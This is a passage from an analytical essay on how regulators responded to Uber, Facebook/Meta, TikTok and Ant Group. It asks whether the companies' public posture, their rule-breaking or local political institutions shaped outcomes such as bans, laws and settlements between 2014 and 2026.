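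German newspapers of all political leanings criticised Uber's aggressive style, and ministers from both main parties condemned its disregard for the rules. This is the best evidence from continental Europe that Uber's public posture mattered. By ignoring the early injunctions, Uber allowed the taxi trade to present itself as defending the rule of law rather than its own income. This defiance helped Uber's opponents recruit allies, but the lawsuits and the ban rested on licensing rules older than Uber.

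Sweden treated Uber differently. It had deregulated its taxi market in 1990, and Swedish officials saw Uber as one more taxi operator. The marketing head of Stockholm's oldest taxi company welcomed its arrival. The main problem was tax, because Uber paid drivers from the Netherlands and the Swedish tax agency had no record of their earnings. Undercover operations led to the conviction of 21 drivers, and Uber gave up UberPop in May 2016. A government commission then recommended replacing the compulsory taximeter with equipment that could report app fares to the tax authorities, which would let the licensed service continue.

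Denmark shared Sweden's worries about tax and unfair competition, but it passed a law in 2017 that required taximeters and seat sensors, and Uber closed there that April. Uber had taken the same attitude in both countries, and a large part of the difference in outcome was whether drivers needed a meter. The company had already left Hungary in July 2016, after taxi drivers blockaded central Budapest and parliament allowed the authorities to block unlicensed ride-hailing apps.

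French authorities raided Uber but also helped it. On 20 October 2015, after clashes with taxi drivers, police in Marseille suspended UberX in parts of the city. The ICIJ found that MacGann texted Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, who promised to look into it himself, and that the local police chief began to reverse course that evening. Twelve days later, a new order applied only to unlicensed drivers. The authorities denied that Macron's ministry had put pressure on them, but Uber claimed credit in an internal newsletter. Uber evidently kept its access to ministers despite defying regulators.

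The European Court of Justice settled the main legal question in December 2017, in a case brought by a Barcelona taxi drivers' association. Uber argued that it was a digital intermediary, which would have protected it from many national restrictions. The court held that a service like UberPop was a transport service, because Uber recruited non-professional drivers and had decisive influence over the terms on which they worked. Governments could therefore require licences. The court's reasoning did not depend on how politely Uber had behaved. The European Commission had been fairly sympathetic to Uber and had argued that governments should ban such services only as a last resort.

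Uber has since returned to the countries it left, on terms it had resisted. It returned to Budapest in 2024 by sending customers cars from Főtaxi, an established taxi company, and to Denmark in 2025 through a similar arrangement with Dantaxi. In Berlin it had already resorted to connecting passengers with ordinary taxis. Valdez calls this "contentious compliance", meaning that the company obeys just enough of the rules to stay in a market and keeps fighting the rest. Uber can't supply rides in Budapest from elsewhere, so threatening to leave gives it less power than it would give a manufacturer, and it eventually adapts.

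### The American states that wrote Uber's rules

In most of the United States the launch-first method worked. California's public utilities regulator legalised ride-hailing in September 2013, when Uber, Lyft and the smaller Sidecar were already operating. By August 2016, 34 states had passed laws on ride-hailing. By early 2018, 41 had passed the kind Uber wanted, according to a report by two workers' rights groups that the Harvard law professor Benjamin Sachs summarised. Through these laws, states took over matters that cities had traditionally regulated, including safety requirements and drivers' employment status. Thelen cites figures showing that most such bills won the support of more than 70 percent of legislators in both parties.

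Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe a two-step process they call "disruptive regulation". First, a newcomer successfully ignores rules that still apply to everyone else. Then politicians write separate rules for it, so that taxis and ride-hailing cars operate under different laws. They call the result "challenger capture" because the newcomer largely got its way. Customers and drivers had little independent influence and depended on whichever company's interests happened to match theirs.

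In Austin, Texas, Uber ran an in-app campaign against a council member who wanted tighter rules. In May 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to stop the city from requiring fingerprint checks on their drivers. They lost the vote and shut down their services there within days. The following year the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules, as the companies had wanted, and both came back. Lyft, the friendlier company, had used the same tactics and gained just as much.

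Labour rules followed a similar course at first. Seattle's city council voted 9–0 in 2015 to let drivers unionise, but opponents delayed the law in court for years. In 2020 Uber and several other app companies drafted Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that classed their drivers as independent contractors, and with their allies spent about $200 million campaigning for it. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, describes state-by-state campaigns to override local standards and prevent drivers from becoming employees. The unions have done better recently. Washington State set minimum pay and benefits for drivers in 2022, Massachusetts voters gave them bargaining rights in 2024, and California did the same in 2025.

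### Tone, rule-breaking or local politics

Uber's tone explains little of the difference in how cities responded. It was roughly the same in New York, Berlin and Stockholm in 2014, so it can't account for why New York gave way, Berlin shut Uber out and Stockholm adapted its rules. Nor does Kalanick's manner explain the later restrictions, since London's second refusal, the New York cap and the recent labour laws all came under his politer successor. Thelen was struck by how little the company's scandals slowed it in the United States.

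Rule-breaking explains the restrictions better than Uber's public posture does. Authorities in London and Germany gave it as the reason for their decisions, and London returned the licence when Uber fixed the faults. But Uber also broke the rules in Portland and much of California, where officials responded by changing the rules. Breaking the law seems to have exposed Uber to a ban without determining whether one would follow.

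How governments responded to Uber depended mostly on local politics, especially how quickly Uber's opponents organised and where they fought. German taxi companies had national associations that could go straight to court. American ones fought city by city, and Uber could tell each city that its neighbours were more modern. Thelen found that the taxi industry featured in 58 percent of German newspaper articles about Uber's regulation up to June 2016, but in 23 percent of American ones. In a 2019 lecture (reported in STIAS 2019), she advised governments to act quickly, because once Uber has a large and loyal customer base "it's hard to take away".

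Thelen and Valdez disagree about how much the existing rules mattered. Thelen points out that Germany and most American cities both limited the number of taxis, yet responded to Uber in opposite ways. Valdez, who compared New York, Madrid and Berlin, thinks the rules already in force largely determined how far Uber could grow, and so how much power it acquired. They may be looking at different rules. Uber's cars mostly competed with taxis under the law on pre-booked hire cars. New York did not limit the number of hire cars before 2018, whereas German law required a hire car to return to its base after each trip unless it had another booking. If the hire-car rules are the relevant ones, the German and American markets differed more than their taxi limits suggest, and Uber's early advantage in New York came partly from a gap in the law that predated the company.

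*Platforms´ regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe* notes that most studies of platform regulation cover a single city or a few exceptional ones. Uber opened in hundreds of cities, and those that let it in without much argument are unlikely to have case studies.

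## Social media: Facebook, TikTok and the hearings, 2016–2026

Unlike Uber, which replaced its chief executive in 2017 and became politer, Facebook kept Mark Zuckerberg. Over ten years he dismissed his critics, apologised to them, refused to meet some of them, blocked news in one country and apologised again. Facebook's parent company was renamed Meta in 2021. Governments' responses depended more on the jurisdiction than on his manner. The United States held many hearings and passed few laws, while Britain, Australia and the European Union legislated on much the same complaints. The case of TikTok, a rival video app, comes closest to a controlled test of whether a company's public posture provokes backlash, because TikTok angered Congress within hours of a vote on a bill against it.

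### The "crazy idea" and the 2018 hearings

Two days after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, Zuckerberg told a technology conference that it was "a pretty crazy idea" to think false news on Facebook had influenced the result. Ten months later Facebook disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought about 3,000 adverts, and he said he regretted having been so dismissive. In October 2017 three senators introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have required platforms to disclose who paid for online political adverts. Congress never passed it. Germany passed a law in June 2017 allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that left illegal posts up, but German ministers had been pressing Facebook about hate speech since 2015.

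In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz, but it also collected their friends' data, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Zuckerberg said nothing in public for four days. He then apologised repeatedly and testified to Congress for about ten hours on 10 and 11 April. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook made money from a free service, he replied, "Senator, we run ads." Facebook's share price rose 4.5 percent on the first day of testimony.

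The Federal Trade Commission had opened its investigation before Mark Zuckerberg testified. In July 2019, 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, it fined Facebook $5 billion for handling users' data in ways that broke a 2012 privacy settlement. Britain's data regulator fined the company £500,000, the most the law then allowed.

The hearings did not lead Congress to pass a general privacy law. A House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override state laws. California had passed a privacy law in June 2018, after a property developer gathered signatures for a privacy ballot measure he had started before the scandal. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against the measure but stopped supporting that campaign during the week of the hearings. The scandal and the apologies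 probably helped the California law pass by prompting Facebook to withdraw.

Members of Congress hold hearings for reasons besides passing laws. The political scientists Jeffery Talbert, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in 1995 that committees use hearings with no bill attached to claim an issue before a rival committee does. Ju Yeon Park scored members' statements in House hearings from 1997 to 2016 for grandstanding and found that members with less power over legislation grandstanded more. She later found that voters rewarded members for grandstanding. A member can therefore gain support by scolding a chief executive on television, whether or not a law follows.

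Hearings can still hurt the people they target. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler estimated that 20 extra days of investigative hearings in a month lower a president's approval rating by about 2.5 points. Facebook's reputation also suffered, but its revenue grew by more than a third in 2018.

### An empty chair in London

In March 2018 a British parliamentary committee investigating disinformation invited Zuckerberg to testify. He refused several times and sent subordinates instead, though he met leaders of the European Parliament that May. In November the committee invited politicians from eight other countries to join it, and they questioned a Facebook vice-president beside an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name on it. In its final report, in February 2019, the committee accused him of contempt for Parliament and said companies like Facebook should not be allowed to behave like "digital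 gangsters". It called for a compulsory code of ethics and an independent regulator.

Britain got its regulator four years and eight months later, when the Online Safety Act of October 2023 let Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting, fine platforms up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. Zuckerberg's refusal clearly affected the committee's language, but its effect on the Act is harder to find, because the government had published its first proposals in October 2017 and in May 2018 had promised to legislate. Disinformation and election law, the committee's main subjects, had also mostly dropped out of the Act when it passed. Bereaved parents had more influence on its contents. The best known was Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly died at 14 after seeing self-harm material on Instagram, which Facebook owned.

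### Turning off Australia's news

Australia's competition regulator concluded in 2019 that Google and Facebook had far more bargaining power than news publishers. The government drafted a code that would make them negotiate payments to publishers, with an arbitrator choosing between the two sides' final offers if the talks failed. Facebook warned in 2020 that it would stop carrying news rather than accept the code. The bill passed the lower house on 17 February 2021, and the next morning Australians could no longer read or share news on Facebook. The block also wiped the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities, a few days before covid-19 vaccinations began. Scott Morrison, the prime minister, called Facebook's actions "as arrogant as they were disappointing".

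The government settled with Facebook five days after the block began, and Parliament passed an amended law on 25 February. The law required the treasurer to give a platform a month's notice before applying the code to it, and to consider what the platform had already contributed to Australian journalism through private deals. Publishers and platforms also got up to two months of mediation before any arbitration. Facebook restored news and signed deals with publishers, and the government did not apply the code to it in the years that followed.

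The Australian bill had already passed one chamber when Facebook blocked news there in February 2021, so the block can't have caused the law. It did win Facebook changes that months of ordinary lobbying had not. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported whistleblowers' claims that Facebook had deliberately blocked too much to gain leverage, which the company said was a technical error. Canada passed a similar law in June 2023 despite the same threat, and Parliament did not back down when Meta removed news from its Canadian platforms that August.

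Meta's victory in Australia was also temporary. In March 2024 the company said it would not renew its deals with publishers, and in December the government announced a charge that large platforms could reduce by paying publishers for news.

### Haugen's documents and the apology to parents

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021. One slide summarised research on Instagram with the words "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October, and soon afterwards to parliamentary committees in London and Brussels. Facebook paused its plan for a children's Instagram, but a spokesman belittled her by pointing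 out that she had worked there for less than two years and had no direct reports.

Two senators responded in February 2022 by introducing the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025. Congress did pass a narrow law in May 2025 that requires platforms to take down sexual images posted without the subject's consent.

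State attorneys general did more with the documents. A group of them announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021. In October 2023, a coalition of 33 states sued Meta in federal court, while other states sued in their own courts.

On 31 January 2024 Zuckerberg testified to Congress for the eighth time. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he had apologised to the families sitting behind him, some of whom had lost children. Zuckerberg stood up, turned round and told them he was sorry for everything they had been through. He did not say that Meta was responsible, and the states continued their lawsuit. This is a fairly clear example of an apology without concessions, since Meta did not announce restricted accounts for teenagers until September.

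### Verdicts and the 2026 settlement

Juries found against Meta twice in March 2026, Fortune reported that May. In Los Angeles, jurors held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design and awarded about $6 million to a young woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. In a separate suit brought by New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had broken state law by harming children's mental health and safety.

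The multistate trial opened on 18 August 2026, and eight days later the attorneys general announced a settlement with Meta. Its terms, listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), include up to $17 billion over ten years and an independent auditor. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The terms were subject to a judge's approval when announced. The settlement came almost three years after the states had sued and almost five after Haugen testified. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

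Florida stayed out of the settlement, and its attorney general called the money "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so $17 billion spread evenly over ten years would cost it less than 1 percent of that a year. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Gioino (2026) that the deal did not go as far as what his state had already won (*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts also continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

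Meta (2026) presented the agreement as "building on our longstanding efforts" to support teenagers and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The company had a financial interest in sounding public-spirited. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026), the deal pays out in full only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions. If they do, the daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour.

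In this lawsuit Meta's public posture was part of the alleged offence. The states accused it of lying to families about how safe its platforms were, and the settlement forbids it to make misleading statements about its safety features. Meta would have been harder to sue for deception if it had bluntly admitted the risks, although the states also accused it of designing its apps to be compulsive and of illegally collecting data from children under 13. News From The States reported that Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

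### Binding laws elsewhere

Other governments passed laws while Congress held hearings. In most cases, official work on the law began well before the Facebook episode that might seem to have prompted it.

| Measure | First official step | Outcome | Facebook episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian news bargaining law | Regulator's recommendation, July 2019 | Passed February 2021 | News block, February 2021 |
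| EU Digital Services Act | Commission's proposal, December 2020 | Adopted October 2022 | Haugen in Brussels, November 2021 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Consultation paper, October 2017 | Passed October 2023 | Zuckerberg's refusals, 2018; Haugen in London, October 2021 |
| Australian under-16 rule | Prime minister's promise, September 2024 | Passed November 2024 | End of news deals, announced March 2024 |
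| US Kids Online Safety Act | Senate bill, February 2022 | Passed Senate only, July 2024 | Haugen in the Senate, October 2021; apology, January 2024 |

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. Haugen's evidence may have made the final text stricter, since members of the European Parliament were still amending it when she spoke to them, but its basic structure was already in place.

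Australia moved fastest, with Parliament passing its under-16 rule about a week after the government introduced the bill. The rule, which took effect in December 2025, requires platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Politicians had been reading Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, and News Corp's newspapers had campaigned for a higher age limit since May 2024. News Corp was also one of the publishers about to lose Meta's payments, so Meta's retreat from news may have made it an influential enemy, over money more than over its public posture.

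Political institutions explain much of the contrast with the United States. A British or Australian government can usually pass its own bills, whereas most American bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. The American parties also wanted different things. Republicans mostly accused Facebook of censoring too much, while Democrats mostly accused it of removing too little. Facebook was also a foreign company everywhere except the United States. When Congress targeted a foreign platform, TikTok, in 2024, it passed a law in seven weeks.

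### TikTok's message to its users

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and Chinese law can require it to hand data to the state. Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in 2020, but courts blocked him. TikTok then offered a plan called Project Texas, under which Oracle, an American software company, would store Americans' data. ByteDance later admitted that it had used the app to spy on journalists. In March 2023 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, faced very hostile questions from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A Senate bill that could have led to a ban then stalled, and TikTok seemed safe.

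A few House members had started work on a new bill that same month. The New York Times interviewed 15 of the people involved for an article reprinted in full in the Office of Steve Scalise's *Thunder Run* (2024). By August, Scalise, the Republican majority leader, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the committee that had questioned Chew, had handed the project to the House's select committee on China. Justice Department officials joined in November and explained how to word the bill to survive a free-speech challenge. The group worked in secret, mainly to keep lobbyists away. Quiet politics, in Culpepper's sense, usually favours business, but here lawmakers used it against a company.

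The bill's sponsors, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, announced it on 5 March 2024 with the support of about 50 House members. If ByteDance did not sell TikTok within about six months, app stores could no longer offer it. The White House had already indicated that President Biden would sign the bill, according to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024).

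From the evening of 6 March, TikTok showed users a notice warning of a "total ban". It asked for their postcode and then directed them to phone their representative. Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) reported that some offices received as many as 50 calls, and the New York Times reported hundreds in others. Representative John Curtis of Utah told Deseret News (2024) that some callers asked his staff, "So, what's a congressman?" A few callers threatened to harm themselves or members of Congress, and one office switched off its phones.

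The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill on the afternoon of 7 March by 50 votes to 0. Curtis said the unanimous vote "would not have happened" without the stunt. Krishnamoorthi told the New York Times that the stunt turned "a lot of lean yeses into hell yeses". He said in The Dispatch's *How a Bipartisan Group Overcame the Odds* that it had lost TikTok "a lot" of votes, but would not give a number.

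These are unusually direct statements that a company's behaviour changed votes, but the people making them wanted the law and had every reason to portray TikTok as damaging its own cause. Before voting that day, the committee held a classified hearing with the Justice Department, the FBI and intelligence officials (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *TikTok on the Clock*, 2024). That briefing could also have influenced members, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the phone calls. The Dispatch's reporters found that the bill had broad support from both parties before it appeared, and that lawmakers' anger about TikTok videos on the war in Gaza had been building since October 2023. The Internet Governance Project (2024) blamed a campaign inside the government, led by the Justice Department.

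The campaign did not change the bill's text either. The committee sent it to the House "without amendment", according to its report on the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024).

On 13 March the House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65, under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, or 278 of the 417 votes. The bill could have lost 74 supporters and still passed. Unless the phone calls moved more members than that, they widened the margin without changing the outcome.

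Mass campaigns sometimes work. In 2012 an online protest led by sites such as Wikipedia persuaded Congress to shelve two anti-piracy bills within days, and in 2015 Uber used a campaign to beat New York's mayor. Those campaigns showed politicians that many voters cared. TikTok's critics, however, feared that a Chinese-owned app could mobilise millions of Americans, and its phone campaign had just done so. Gallagher told reporters that "in a weird way it almost proves the point". In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), McMorris Rodgers and Krishnamoorthi both cited the campaign as a reason to pass the bill. Urging customers to contact Congress is ordinarily lawful, so using the campaign as a reason to pass the bill comes close to punishing speech, although the bill was drafted before the campaign began.

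Part of the anger also came from a mistake. Krishnamoorthi told the House that TikTok had used location data to target children, but users had typed in their own postcodes, as Axios clarified in a correction. TikTok said it had sent the notices only to adults.

The Senate was less enthusiastic than the House. *TikTok regulation bill's future looking wobbly in Senate* (Jalonick, 2024) described the bill's prospects there as uncertain in late March, while calls and threats kept coming in. By then, TikTok had switched to adverts showing nuns and ranchers who used the app. In April the House speaker attached the bill to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which the Senate passed by 79 votes to 18. Biden signed it on 24 April. The only change senators obtained gave ByteDance nine months to sell instead of six, so the law was slightly milder after the campaign.

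### The ban that did not happen

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, mainly because of the data China could collect about Americans. TikTok went offline for less than a day. When it returned, the day before Trump took office, it thanked him by name in a message to users. Trump had opposed the bill in March 2024, which alarmed its sponsors, and as president he repeatedly postponed enforcing the law.

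ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture on 22 January 2026. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, together own 45 percent, and that ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent. The law counts a company as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold 20 percent or more. The joint venture will license ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrain it on American data. The law also prohibits cooperation with ByteDance on operating the algorithm, so FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that the arrangement could be illegal.

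Officials outside Congress have since been less suspicious of TikTok. Government lawyers concluded in July 2026 that federal employees could use the app again, a conclusion that Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked. In August the administration lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices, according to *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer* (Sunil, 2026). Senator Ed Markey, who thinks the law was rushed but the security risk is real, had complained in a letter in May that the new company had disclosed little about its safeguards (Markey, 2026). The House's China committee scheduled a hearing with the company's security chief for 15 September.

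Worries about manipulation have also continued since Chinese control ended. Within days of the transfer, users accused TikTok of suppressing videos critical of Trump. Fortune reported that the company blamed a power cut at a data centre and that California's governor ordered an investigation.

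## Ant Group and China's technology crackdown, 2020–2025

Chinese regulators were already preparing new lending rules when Jack Ma criticised them in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, just as American lawmakers had written the TikTok bill before the app's users started calling them. But the regulators published the rules and stopped Ant Group's roughly $34 billion share sale, which would have been the largest in history, only after he had spoken. The effect of Ma's speech is harder to judge than that of the TikTok calls, because Chinese officials seldom publish records of how they reach decisions and much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials quoted in the press.

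### How Ant made money from other people's loans

Ant grew out of Alipay, a payment service that Alibaba created to hold an online shopper's money until the goods arrived. According to *Jack Ma’s stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face* (Chandler and McGregor, 2020), more than 730 million people used the Alipay app every month by 2020. They could also use it to invest, buy insurance and borrow. Lending had overtaken payments as Ant's biggest source of revenue.

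At first Ant made loans itself and sold them on to banks. The Economist's *Regulators spoil Ant's party less than 48 hours before it starts trading* explains that Ant changed its method because officials capped this practice in 2018. Customers still applied through Alipay, but a bank now supplied nearly all the money and bore nearly all the risk of default. Ant collected a "technology-service fee" for arranging the loan. About 98 percent of the credit it arranged was on other firms' books.

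The rules that regulators proposed in November 2020 would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If customers borrowed 100 billion yuan through Ant, its own share would rise from 2 billion yuan to 30 billion. If Ant earned a 2 percent fee on the banks' share and 10 percent interest on its own (both figures are invented), its income would roughly double, from 2.16 billion yuan (1.96 billion in fees and 0.2 billion in interest) to 4.4 billion (1.4 billion in fees and 3 billion in interest). But the return on the money it committed would fall from 108 percent to about 15 percent. If 3 percent of the loans went bad, its losses would rise from 60 million yuan to 900 million.

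By June 2020 Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of outstanding loans. If the rule had applied to all of them, Ant's share would have risen from 43 billion yuan to 645 billion. It could have borrowed some of that, but the draft limited a lender's borrowing to five times its net assets, so Ant's shareholders would have had to provide at least 107 billion yuan (about $16 billion), nearly half of what it hoped to raise from the share sale.

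The effect on Ant's share price might have been worse. Investors had valued the company at about 40 times its expected annual earnings, as they would a global payments firm, while most Chinese banks traded at less than ten times earnings. Ant had encouraged investors to compare it with technology firms by asking brokers to assign technology analysts to cover it and, months before the sale, changing its name from Ant Financial to Ant Group.

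### Ten days in the autumn of 2020

Ant set the price of its shares on the night of 23 October. The next day Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, to an audience that included some of China's most senior bankers and regulators. He told them he had been torn about whether to speak, according to the blog Interconnected's translation.

Ma compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, to a "seniors club". He argued that they treated the diseases of Europe's ageing banks, whereas China's problem was that it hardly had a financial system yet. In his view, Chinese regulators were good at intervening but poor at watching and understanding new businesses, and they kept issuing documents about what people could not do. "We cannot use yesterday's way to manage the future," he said. He accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because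 they lent against collateral, and wanted them to judge borrowers using large amounts of data instead. He also quoted President Xi Jinping twice to support his argument.

Ant's own business was judging borrowers from data, so this was lobbying as well as provocation. It also contradicted the official message at the conference, where Vice-president Wang Qishan had said in a recorded address that the industry should concentrate on preventing financial risk (Fortune, 2020).

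Mowbray (2020), in *Trending in China*, described Chinese social media users applauding the speech under a hashtag that translates as "Jack Ma dares say it", although others thought he had become arrogant. Alibaba's New York shares closed at a record high three days after the speech. But Reuters reported that people close to Ma had tried to persuade him to tone the speech down and that senior regulators were furious.

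*Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) reports that a newspaper affiliated with the central bank published commentaries on three successive days from 31 October, rebutting Ma's arguments one by one. Also on 31 October, a committee chaired by Vice-premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat similar financial businesses alike, whatever kind of company ran them. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The central bank and the banking regulator published the draft lending rules that day.

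The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing. The China Project's *Ant Group IPO suspended after Jack Ma criticizes regulators* reported that the exchange cited the regulators' interview and a change in the regulatory environment. Officials had created both reasons the day before. Jo's *Chinese Financial Authorities Explain Ant Group IPO Delay* reported that the securities regulator added on 5 November that the changes could seriously affect Ant's business structure and how it made money.

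### Anger, preparation or protection

Many journalists concluded that Ma's speech had led officials to stop the listing. The Wall Street Journal reported on 12 November that Xi had stopped it personally. The Economist thought regulators might have been acting on a grudge, since they could have intervened much earlier. Anger would explain the newspaper rebuttals and why officials stepped in only after others had approved the sale, but not how they had detailed rules ready nine days after the speech.

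Regulators had been working toward those rules for years. Zhang found that the central bank was already drafting stricter capital requirements for financial technology firms in 2018. It issued a series of measures against risky digital finance in the summer of 2020, and after Ant applied to list, it signalled that it would regulate the company as a financial holding company, which is closer to how it treats a banking group. The news site TechNode reported that the central bank had also rewritten its mandate days before the speech to cover digital payment providers. Regulators kept the 30 percent requirement too. In February 2021 the banking regulator imposed it on banks that lent jointly with internet platforms, which officials would have had little reason to do if they had invented it to humiliate Ma.

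Rui Ma, a technology analyst whom Chandler and McGregor quote, thinks Jack Ma and his executives probably knew that stricter rules were coming. She wonders whether the speech was a desperate final attempt to win over public opinion. Zhang also thinks he was probably lobbying against the rules. If they are right, the speech was a response to the coming regulation and did not cause it.

But long preparation doesn't explain why regulators let the sale get so far. Zhang argues that they had different interests. The securities regulator wanted Ant to list on STAR, Shanghai's new market for technology shares, and hurried the application through. The central bank, which would have had to rescue any banks that failed because of bad loans, had been worried for years.

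Officials said they were protecting investors. The Shanghai sale had attracted about $2.8 trillion of orders and caused a frenzy among individual investors (Fortune, 2020). If trading had begun on 5 November, those investors would have owned shares in a company whose main source of growth the government had proposed to restrict three days earlier. The South China Morning Post reported that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an opinion piece saying the delay was good for investors and for the long-term health of the market. Protecting investors was a good reason to stop the sale once the draft rules were out. But the same officials had chosen when to publish the draft, and they could have done so before Ant set its price.

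A government investigation found that well-connected members of the political elite had invested in Ant, and Zhang reports that unease about this was another reason for the suspension. Traditional banks had also been pressing regulators to be stricter with Ant, and they benefited quickly. Shares in China Merchants Bank rose 18 percent in Hong Kong in the first seven trading days of November, according to Caixin Global's *Jack Ma’s Botched Ant IPO Becomes a Boost for State Banks* (2020).

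The speech was probably only a trigger for the crackdown. Without it, Ant would probably have listed on 5 November and faced much the same rules some months later. Its shares would then have fallen, but it would have kept the $34 billion.

Ant's contrition did not help. Ant promised on 3 November to embrace regulation, and Andrew Polk, a consultant, told TechNode that the company had come out of the previous day's meeting thoroughly cowed. TechNode's sources said that Chinese officials usually let entrepreneurs off if they show respect. They cited ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, who apologised in 2018 when regulators acted against his jokes app. The app never came back, but ByteDance thrived.

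### Penalties and restructuring

The campaign soon went beyond lending. On 10 November 2020 the antitrust regulator published draft rules for internet platforms, and Chinese technology shares lost nearly $300 billion in two days. In December the Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". The regulator began investigating Alibaba that month, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to choose between Alibaba and its rivals.

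Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months after the suspension, until he appeared in a video for rural teachers in January 2021. Regulators made Ant apply to become a financial holding company and move its consumer loans into a new, separately capitalised firm. That firm opened in June 2021 with 8 billion yuan of capital and had 18.5 billion by early 2023. Ant therefore did need more capital, though less than the worked example suggests, partly because it had shrunk its lending.

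In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, with his voting rights falling from more than 50 percent to 6.2 percent. Exchanges make companies wait to list after a change of control, so this also delayed any new attempt to go public. In July regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan ($985 million) for offences that included poor consumer protection and breaches of payment and money-laundering rules. They also said they had mostly finished correcting the company's faults.

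### Zhang's theory of laxity and crackdown

Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who studied public shaming by Chinese antitrust officials, thinks the sequence follows from how China regulates. The top leaders are powerful but know little about particular industries, so they depend on regulators for information. Regulators depend on the leaders for promotion, so they have little reason to report problems or act when the leaders want growth. From 2018 to 2020, the government's annual reports called for a tolerant and cautious approach to internet platforms.

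Companies encourage this laxity. They sell early stakes to politically connected investors, hire former officials and fund academics who advise on legislation. Alipay began in a legal grey area, and Ma said he was prepared to go to jail over it. It received a licence only in 2011, much as Uber won legal recognition by operating first. Online firms lobbied for years to weaken an e-commerce law, and legislators dropped or softened many of the stricter rules before passing it in 2018.

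Censorship suppresses customers' complaints until they become protests. Ezubao, which claimed to match lenders with borrowers online, was a fraud that cost more than 900,000 users almost 50 billion yuan. Its victims protested in 34 cities. When a crisis like this reaches China's leaders, they launch a campaign, and agencies compete to show that they are enforcing the new policy. Because courts rarely restrain them, the agencies tend to go too far.

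Zhang calls this the HAPPY model, after five features: the process is hierarchical, leaders are adaptable, regulators are parochial, firms are pliant and the public must "yelp" to be heard. In her account, Ma's speech challenged the legitimacy of financial regulation so openly that regulators reported to the leaders what they had been holding back about Ant.

The theory explains why officials tolerated the same conduct for years and then punished it severely. JD.com, a rival retailer, had complained about Alibaba's treatment of merchants, which dated from 2015, but the antitrust authority did not open a formal investigation until two months after the speech. The theory also explains why a dispute about lending spread to unrelated businesses.

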